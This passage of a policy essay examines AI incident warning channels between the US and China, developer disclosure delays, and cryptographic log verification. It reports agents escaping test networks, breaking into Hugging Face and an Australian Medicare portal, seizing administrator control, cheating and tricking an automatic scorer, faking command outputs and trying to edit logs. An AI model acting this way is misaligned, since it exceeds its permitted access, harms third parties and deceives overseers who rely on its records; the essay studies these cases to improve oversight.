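Researchers have suggested several ways to fill these gaps. The oldest suggestion is from Christian Ruhl, who also proposed the button for confirming receipt. His *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) called for an agreement modelled on the 1971 one on nuclear accidents.

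Two more proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings like those under the 1998 U.S.-China maritime agreement. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh describe a narrower line for urgent notices. They published these provisional recommendations after the Beijing summit. The Asia Society paper expects a mix of technical and political talks to develop over at least one or two years.

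| Proposal | What prompts a message | Offices | Contents | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents hotline (2024) | Military systems that malfunction; a civilian model that seeks money and access to infrastructure | The existing leaders' and defence lines, or a new one | An explanation of the incident; notice of large training runs and new military AI | None |
| Risk and incident dialogue | Types of incident that the two sides define together | Appointed representatives, with technical, industry and cyber subgroups | Incident notices; routine information about risks and domestic rules | Joint review after an incident |
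| Notification channel (2026) | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | US State Department and its model-testing partner; China's foreign ministry and internet regulator | Technical facts on a shared form, without attribution | None |
| Layered talks (2026) | No fixed trigger; early talks on cyber and biological misuse | Model-testing bodies under political oversight | Methods for testing models and thresholds for danger | Access to models, if the two sides can agree on it |

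None of the proposals would let the receiver of an urgent warning check it. This is partly deliberate. Elmgren and Koh want a channel that is voluntary, imposes no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage. They argue that it would cost little to establish, though it would take time. They also worry that China might demand concessions for joining, and insisting on inspections would give it more reason to do so.

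The joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose comes closest to verification. Two navies both see a near-collision, but after an AI incident the victim would have records of what the agent did on its network, while the sender would have records of why it did so. A review would be much more useful if each side brought its own records.

Elmgren and Koh's rule about attribution is that the channel should handle accidents, thefts and misuse by non-state actors, and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. The practical problem is that when agents turn up in a hospital, the receiving government does not yet know which kind of incident it faces. A message that describes the agents' behaviour in detail but does not say who started them leaves out what that government's leaders most want to know. But the rule lets technicians exchange addresses and fixes without first agreeing on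 blame, and the sender could follow a technical notice with a statement about responsibility on a political line.

Ruhl's version covers more, including advance notice of large training runs. Such notices would do little to prevent misreading, for the reasons given earlier, and the US government may no longer know which runs to announce. When Ruhl wrote, an order by President Biden required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

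In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that a model from a third country's laboratory is gathering money on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure, and it calls Washington. A warning about another country's model is easier to believe than one about the sender's own, because the sender has less to hide. This does not hold if the sender wants to turn the receiver against the third country.

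Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff in each country. In the US, the State Department, which already runs the American nuclear risk reduction center, would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office that tests frontier models. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI services.

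The Asia Society paper explains why this may not be enough. CAISI has expertise but little authority, because its testing agreements with companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a model's release. It is also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

China has a similar gap. Its foreign ministry can speak to Americans but cannot direct the police, the planners or the armed forces. Its nearest counterpart to CAISI is a network of research institutes, which does no testing itself. A warning could therefore reach an expert who has no power to act, or an official who does not understand it.

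Two of the proposals would have officials practise before an emergency. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges to keep the line in use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy call for "a habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Routine reports would also help each side judge the other's honesty, as the American and Soviet naval reviews did.

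### What each side is afraid of giving away

Chinese leaders have their own reasons to want warnings. Elmgren and Koh note that Xi has named "technological loss of control" as a concern, and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Ruhl also finds support for such measures in the army, citing Zhou Bo, a senior colonel who has praised the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as a model.

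But Chinese officials have also suspected that American warnings about AI serve American interests. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing first saw the claims about Mythos as hype or a pretext for denying China access. Officials later worried that American companies would keep such tools for themselves and leave Chinese telephone and transport networks exposed. That worry gives China a reason to want a warning line, but its earlier suspicion could make it doubt the warnings.

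Calls to slow AI development invite the same suspicion in Beijing, because a pause by both countries would preserve an American lead. Trump fears the opposite, that a slowdown would help China catch up. Beijing's fear could be justified if both countries slowed down, since the lead would stay roughly as it was, and Trump's could be justified if only the United States did. Neither government can easily check whether the other has stopped training models, so each has reason to fear the outcome that would hurt it.

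American chip controls add to the distrust. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said that Washington had to deal with the friction it had created. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice.

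American officials fear that China will steal their AI technology. Before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A detailed incident report might help a thief, since it could describe what a model can do and which security flaw let it out. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it. The Asia Society paper warns that people in Washington can easily hear this argument as a demand for American technology.

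The talks can also serve as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommend them for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but because it is public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

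Some experts therefore expect modest results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, VOA reported. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has helped, because it leaves him freer to approve talks. If Chan is right, a strong new Chinese model could make Washington less willing to share information just as the channel became more important.

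### One warning, from escape to decision

Suppose an American company is testing how well its AI agents find security flaws, and one agent escapes the test and breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. The hours below are invented, but a real warning would probably have to go through each step.

- **Hour 0.** The agent leaves the test network and reaches the hospital.
- **Hour 12 (delay).** The company notices. It could take longer if the agent falsified its logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do during a break-in that July.
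- **Hour 20 (delay, softening).** The company agrees on what to report. The engineers call it an escape, and the lawyers prefer "unexpected network activity". Nobody has yet worked out that the Chinese addresses belong to a hospital.
- **Hour 26 (delay).** The report reaches the right American office. Several agencies have a claim to the problem and none clearly owns it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report.
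- **Hour 36 (delay, softening).** The agencies agree on a text for Beijing. Intelligence officials remove details that might reveal American hacking methods, and others worry about the trade talks. "Out of control" becomes "under investigation".
- **Hour 37 (disbelief).** The message arrives in Beijing. Keys can prove that it came from Washington. An official who thinks Americans exaggerate the dangers of AI may still set it aside, or wonder what Washington wants.
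- **Hour 40 (delay).** The message reaches people who can act on it. The foreign ministry has had to find technicians who understand it and a superior who will let them contact the hospital.
- **Hour 50 (disbelief).** Investigators compare the message with the hospital's records. They find the agent where the Americans said it was, but they also find that it copied patient files. The company did not know about the files. To the investigators, the omission looks deliberate.
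- **Hour 60 (disbelief).** China's leaders decide whether to accept the explanation, demand more evidence or retaliate. A new chip rule or a quarrel over Taiwan that week could make them less willing to believe it.

If the hospital's own staff found the agent at hour 30, the American message seven hours later would look like an excuse. If the American office had instead sent two lines as soon as it heard from the company at hour 26, the warning would have reached Beijing about three hours before the discovery. An attacker would rarely send such a warning, because it would give the agent away.

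The size of this effect depends on how often honest and hostile governments call early, before the victim notices. Suppose that after a real accident the sender calls early in 30% of cases, late in 60%, and never in 10%, and that after an attack the figures are 5%, 55% and 40%. If China's leaders start out 60% sure that the intrusion was an accident, an early call raises this to 90%, and a late one only to 62%. The receiver in the earlier hospital example held back only when it was more than 75% sure, so the same message could prevent retaliation at hour 27 but fail to at hour 37.

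Faster reporting would also make late warnings look more suspicious. If honest governments called early in 60% of cases and late in 30%, a late call would lower the leaders' estimate of the chance of an accident to 45%.

A warning from China would face similar problems in a different order. The Asia Society paper predicts that the CAC's assessments of threats would reach the top leadership quickly, so Beijing might learn of a serious incident sooner than Washington would. But local officials might hide it for fear of blame, as some did in Wuhan, and officials below the top leadership may not feel free to tell the Americans. In Washington, the message would reach officials who already accuse China of hacking American infrastructure. If they initially saw only a 30% chance that an intrusion was an accident, even an early call would raise this to just 72%, slightly too low for them to hold back.

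## Do AI developers tell governments in time, and can governments check?

A government can warn a rival only about incidents that its own companies have noticed and reported. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia. If the website had been Chinese and OpenAI had taken as long to tell Washington, US officials could not have warned Beijing for most of that summer, even with a perfect hotline.

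Part of a delay like this passes before the company knows what its agents have done, and the rest is the time it then takes to tell anyone outside. A law that sets a reporting deadline can shorten the second period but does little about the first, because the deadline normally runs from when the company finds out.

### Who noticed, and when

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Developer found it | First notice outside the company | First public statement |
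|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key without permission | By 25 May | 25 May | By 16 September | OpenAI, 16 September |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
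| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about eight weeks to detect the break-in and about four more to report it. It found the break-in while searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI began that search because of what had happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

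Hugging Face detected the break-in without OpenAI's help. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that their own agents were responsible, and they told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI reported this quickly, but it learned of its agents' role a week after the attack had ended.

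OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, which it lists in its technical report on the incident. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a server meant for software packages, and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package server. OpenAI shut it down, told the server's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out on 8 July.

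OpenAI therefore had some of the evidence eight weeks before it understood what the evidence meant. A report to the government on 5 July would have described a damaged package server, and few officials would have guessed that Hugging Face would be next.

Anthropic announced that its Claude models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google reportedly did not confirm similar breaches from May until September, after a press report. OpenAI's list of 16 September included several incidents that the company had known about since 25 May and kept to itself for 16 weeks, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

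States rarely admit accidents that only they can see. OpenAI did somewhat better with the Medicare break-in, which it disclosed even though the Australians seem not to have noticed it. But the company was already under scrutiny, and the damage was small. The agent had read internal files and unpublished statistics, but there was no sign that it had touched patients' records.

### After the email arrived

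OpenAI emailed its notice to an address where the public can report security flaws in the systems of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.

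The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. When an aide asked whether anyone had told the institute, the agency's head of security said his team had wanted to be sure of the facts first. OpenAI gave the same reason for its delay.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His complaint was fair. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the matter, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that relays the *Guardian*'s reporting. But Albanese's own government then took more than a week to pass the news from the mailbox to him, and any office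 that might have had to warn another country would also have been waiting.

The Australians could check much of what was in the email. Their testers reproduced the flaw, and their analysts searched the portal's logs for anything the agent had done that the email left out. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that they also looked at three other government sites OpenAI's models had visited, and that Marles said those visits seemed normal. They could not check from their own records when OpenAI first knew, or whether its search had missed other Australian sites, because that evidence was in California.

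### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three researchers examine the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them. OpenAI chose 7 to 13 July as the period they would study. They could read the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

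Cotra said the team's view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had held the team to two days, they might have published a wrong account under METR's name.

OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) corrected that account, finding that within hours the agents already had a general way to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating, so their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked and trick it. About 1,200 agents used the message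 board that week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, did only about 5% of the work, which fits OpenAI's statement that an unreleased research model did most of it.

In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had faked the output of their own commands, mostly as crude experiments. Some had also tried to edit their logs. The researchers saw no sign that these edits had reached the transcripts, but OpenAI had supplied the transcripts. Logs that reveal tampering would have made it easier to determine whether the transcripts had been altered.

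There was also far too much to read, so the team used AI to analyse the transcripts, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' excuses. In one example from the full report, picked out by a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the LessWrong forum, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis failed to point out that this was deceptive.

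In July, METR had asked for outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its team could not question the unreleased model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the agents' behaviour before 7 July and after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the omitted part was probably more important. On 19 July, after the period covered, agents gained administrator control over a group of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI's report describes this, but METR and Redwood did not check that report. The security company CrowdStrike helped confirm the report's main findings while working for OpenAI's lawyers.

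Some LessWrong commenters refused to call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the researchers again. According to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes, and METR took no payment. The published findings were embarrassing enough to suggest that the redactions were a minor problem. OpenAI's choice of week and questions probably affected the result much more.

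The best check in this incident came from the victim, Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI sent it some passwords and keys that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its records. Two companies with separate logs had reached the same conclusion, which meets the definition of verification. If a victim is in another country, that country's government could make the same comparison, provided the warning includes details such as server names.

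A government can also compel a company to produce documents instead of relying on its goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident. Whoever reads the documents still has to understand them.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules matter most for frontier developers.

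| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Largest penalty | Power to demand evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
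| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No right to inspect; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The attorney general can sue |
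| China's cyber-incident reporting measures | Incidents above the lowest of four grades, based on harm such as leaked data or money lost | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law, higher for concealment | Regulators and police can inspect |

If each of these rules had applied to the takeover of OpenAI's package server, and the deadlines had run from 5 July, when staff found it, China's would have fallen the same day. New York's would have fallen on 8 July and the European code's on 10 July, just before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the agents had finished.

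But the American and European rules probably would not have required a report, since nobody was injured or killed. California's rules do cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but they exempt tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking rather than deception, so the exemption may not apply. However, Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to be aiming to deceive humans, and a company lawyer could use that to argue that no report was required.

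The EU Act has a different gap, because it exempts research and testing on models before their developers put them on the market. The model mainly responsible for the incident was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when a model escapes onto the internet. The code of practice is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

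The Medicare break-in was milder still and probably did not have to be reported under any of the American or European laws. These laws focus on disasters, so they leave out many of the small, embarrassing incidents that would let a government learn how honest its companies are. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

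Fines can deter a company from hiding an incident only if somebody might find out. Suppose concealment is worth $10 million to a company with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so the company has reason to report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 1.7%. A $1 million fine would not outweigh the gain even if exposure were certain, so bad publicity and lawsuits would have to provide the rest of the deterrence.

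The American laws have another drawback for a channel between Washington and Beijing. Companies send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them to the federal government but does not have to. No general federal law requires developers to report such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not know, because reporting was voluntary. China's rules set much shorter deadlines, which should get news to Beijing faster. But those rules mainly cover damage to networks in China, so they may not apply when a Chinese agent breaks into a foreign system and leaves its own developer's network unharmed.

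### What companies share voluntarily

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to exchange information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders know little about what they have exchanged. Information about flaws is the easiest for companies that distrust each other to share, because the recipient can test it. In July, for example, JFrog's engineers worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws the agents had used. A claim that a rival's new model is dangerous is much harder to test without access to the model.

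Governments have also begun testing models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute now called CAISI in August 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. In September 2026 the British institute reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without its usual cyber safeguards, had attacked targets outside its assignment in some simulated tests, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Testers who see such results themselves don't have to rely on the company's summary. But the companies decide which models to submit, and may not submit a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

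On 16 September OpenAI promised faster disclosure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and slightly harder ones within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no deadline for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company. OpenAI might therefore disclose within about a week that a model hid a mistake from its user, but it would have no deadline for disclosing a break-in at a foreign ministry.

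OpenAI added that its reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, so a government cannot tell whether six reports came from six incidents or six hundred. The company was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company, could fill some of these gaps. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to them on 12 September, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. Neither pledge meant that testers had started work. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have questioned the decision to let the test continue, instead of reading about it two months later. The arrangement would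 be most useful if evaluators could go to a government without the company's permission, because otherwise the government would learn little more than the company wanted to tell it.

The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors instead. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. An auditor could compare a company's internal list of incidents with those it reported through an incident channel, which would give the government an estimate of the reporting rate. Signing the accord did not by itself set up this check.

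### When the government warns the company

Governments also have to share information with developers, because intelligence agencies may know about a planned theft before the company does. Developers can easily check some of what governments tell them. In 2025 CAISI told OpenAI about two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI did not have to trust CAISI, because its engineers could try the attack themselves. The company later said that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

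When a warning comes from secret intelligence, officials may tell a company that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers but refuse to explain how they know. If the company dismisses the wrong person, it harms an innocent employee and keeps the spy. A head of security with a clearance may hear more but not be allowed to tell colleagues why they should change their plans.

Companies may also doubt the government's motives. Anthropic clashed with the Trump administration in 2026 and temporarily withdrew two models after the government imposed export controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). A company in that position could see a government warning about Chinese hackers as an argument for more controls.

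This doubt matters more when officials ask for expensive precautions. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $500 million, and acting on the warning would certainly prevent it. If replacing passwords and keys costs $50,000, it is worthwhile as long as the warning has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. If stopping a training run for two weeks costs $100 million, the developer would want to be at least 20% sure. Officials who cannot reveal their evidence are therefore more likely to persuade developers to act if they ask for cheap precautions first.

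### How long should a company wait?

OpenAI attributed its four weeks of silence over Medicare to "validating and investigating the facts". It wanted to give the Australians a complete account, but later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

A company has good reason to check before it notifies anyone. Suppose a search of old test runs turns up 200 possible break-ins, of which 20 are real. If the company tells every owner at once, it sends 180 false alarms, and at two days' work each, the owners waste 360 working days. If it investigates for a month first, the owners of the 20 vulnerable systems don't know during that time that they have a hole to close. If criminals have a 5% chance of finding each hole in that month, they will break into one system on average. That might be tolerable for a statistics portal, but hardly for a hospital. The company could avoid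 most of the wasted work and most of the risk by spending two days weeding out the obvious mistakes and then sending short, provisional notices.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets and avoid advertising an unfixed flaw. These are much better reasons for delaying publication than for delaying a private notice. OpenAI's email described the flaw in a few paragraphs without revealing how it had trained the agent. The Australians took the portal offline less than six days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the Australians had reacted as quickly, the portal would have been offline four weeks earlier.

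Governments also like confidentiality. On 18 September, Services Australia's head of security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Staff in the minister's office worried that the company would announce it first. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so publicity could no longer lead another attacker to it, but the government waited six more days before telling the public.

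## Which parts of a message can be checked without giving away secrets?

The evidence that proves a statement may also show a rival where to attack or what to copy. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, their government may gain more from exploiting what they found than from keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access is enough to catch cheating without revealing too much.

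Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programmes and also guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents plot against him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The usual explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had them, but Coe and Vaynman think he was protecting his regime.

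In other cases the trade-off did not prevent checking. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build the ships in the open and spies could count the hulls. Satellites later allowed similar checks on the missile limits of 1972. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for a factory exit. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

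The risk of exposing secrets depends on how much access a check needs and which other secrets are stored with the evidence. A developer's logs of an escaped agent are risky to share because they contain so many of the developer's other secrets. The hospital the agent broke into has its own record of much of what the agent did, and can read it without exposing the developer's secrets, so it makes sense to start with that record.

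### Checks that cost the sender little

A digital signature confirms who sent a message without giving anything away. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver tests the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word, the test fails.

Signatures could also help when a government relays a company's report. If the company signs its technical account and state A forwards the signed text alongside its own statement, state B can check that A's officials did not change "out of control" to "under investigation". A could still refuse to forward the text.

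Next, the receiver can compare the message with its own logs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep a separate record. If the approval record is complete, one such email with no approval on record disproves the claim. To support the claim, an auditor needs a record of every email the claim covers.

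If A says that its agent copied no patient files from the hospital, one genuine log entry showing a copy can likewise prove A wrong. Finding no such entry proves much less, because the hospital may not record every file opened, and an agent with administrator rights could have deleted entries. The hospital's log also contains nothing about the water utilities or why the agent was there.

National technical means do not need the sender's help, and they may reveal an incident that A has not reported at all, which signatures and comparisons of messages with logs cannot do. Satellites are of little use here, but intelligence agencies can watch traffic crossing their own borders, intercept messages and recruit people inside companies. The trade-off then falls on the receiver, because B can use an intercepted email to deter A's next lie only by confronting A with it, and A will then find the leak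 and close it.

### Letting somebody else look

A neutral examiner could read A's logs and tell B only whether they support A's account. Brundage suggests using auditors who vouch for a claim without sharing the evidence. Both governments would have to trust the examiner, and the experience in Iraq is discouraging, because the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN's inspection body there. It is also hard to think of an organisation that both Washington and Beijing would trust and that has enough engineers who understand AI agents.

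Engineers from both countries could do the review together instead. Brundage's model is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. An AI version could begin with a harmless break-in on a test network, after which the two sides would check how well their records matched. They would then learn what a review reveals before they had to review a real incident.

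A computer can also act as the neutral party. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have read, and take out only the answer. A could put in the agents' instructions, B could put in the hospital's internet addresses, and the program would report whether the instructions mentioned any of those addresses before the escape. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, but expects attackers could break into current versions of the technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the versions on AI chips do not yet work across several chips, which rules out checking a large training run. Searching logs for a list of addresses should need only one ordinary machine.

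The most intrusive check is to let B's inspectors read the original records on the company's computers. This would settle more questions than any other method, and it is the closest to the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that the United States proposed and then could not accept for itself.

| Method | Sender | Truth | Omissions | Silence | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes | No | No | No | Nothing |
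| Receiver's own logs | Partly | Partly | On its own networks | Only for incidents that reach it | The details in the message |
| National technical means | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | The receiver's sources |
| Third party or joint review | Yes | Mostly | Within the agreed scope | Only if it can look without a report | Whatever the reviewers leak |
| Direct access to records | Yes | Mostly | At the sites it covers | Partly | Abilities, flaws and customer data |

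The company supplies the logs in every review, and it could have rewritten them after the incident. Cryptography can rule out such changes with little effort.

### A fingerprint every midnight

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The only known way to recover the file from its fingerprint is to guess the contents, so a careful company adds random characters to the file before hashing it to make guessing impractical.

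A developer could use fingerprints like this:

1. Its computers record each action of its agents as a separate log entry.
2. At midnight they compute a fingerprint for every entry. They join the fingerprints in pairs, compute a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeat this until only one is left.
3. The company publishes that last fingerprint, or sends it to B, and keeps the log sealed.
4. After an incident, it opens only the relevant entries and supplies the few other fingerprints that B needs to repeat the calculation.
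5. B repeats the calculation and compares the result with the fingerprint it received at the time.

In a simplified example, the company's log for 3 March has four entries, with the fingerprints 12, 40, 65 and 91. The company joins two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by three, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 76 and the second gives 86. Joining those gives 14, which the company publishes at midnight.

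On 5 March the hospital finds the agent. The company shows B the third entry, which records the agent leaving the test network, and gives it the numbers 91 and 76. Without seeing the other three entries, B computes the third entry's fingerprint, 65, joins it with 91 to get 86, then joins 76 with 86 to get 14. If the company had rewritten the entry on 4 March so that its fingerprint became 66, B would have got 17 and known that something was wrong.

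Anyone could forge a two-digit fingerprint, but a real one has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which makes forgery impractical. Checking an entry takes only a short calculation, even when the log is long. To reveal one entry out of a million and let others check it, the company supplies 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, along with the entry.

The technique is an old one, which *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. A related system, Certificate Transparency, already operates across the internet. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a version built for AI agents. The system added about 48 millionths of a second to each action, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 actions on a public blockchain cost $2.30. In tests, it caught every attempted edit, deletion and reordering. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor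 investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys. But a government that forced the company to hand over the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

The company still has until midnight to change the day's log, so hourly fingerprints would be better. It might also publish two fingerprints, one for the true log and one for an innocent version, and later reveal whichever log suited it. So the rules should allow only one fingerprint per period, published in an agreed place. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat a second, conflicting fingerprint as evidence of misbehaviour. Publishing a fingerprint still does not oblige anyone to produce the log behind it.

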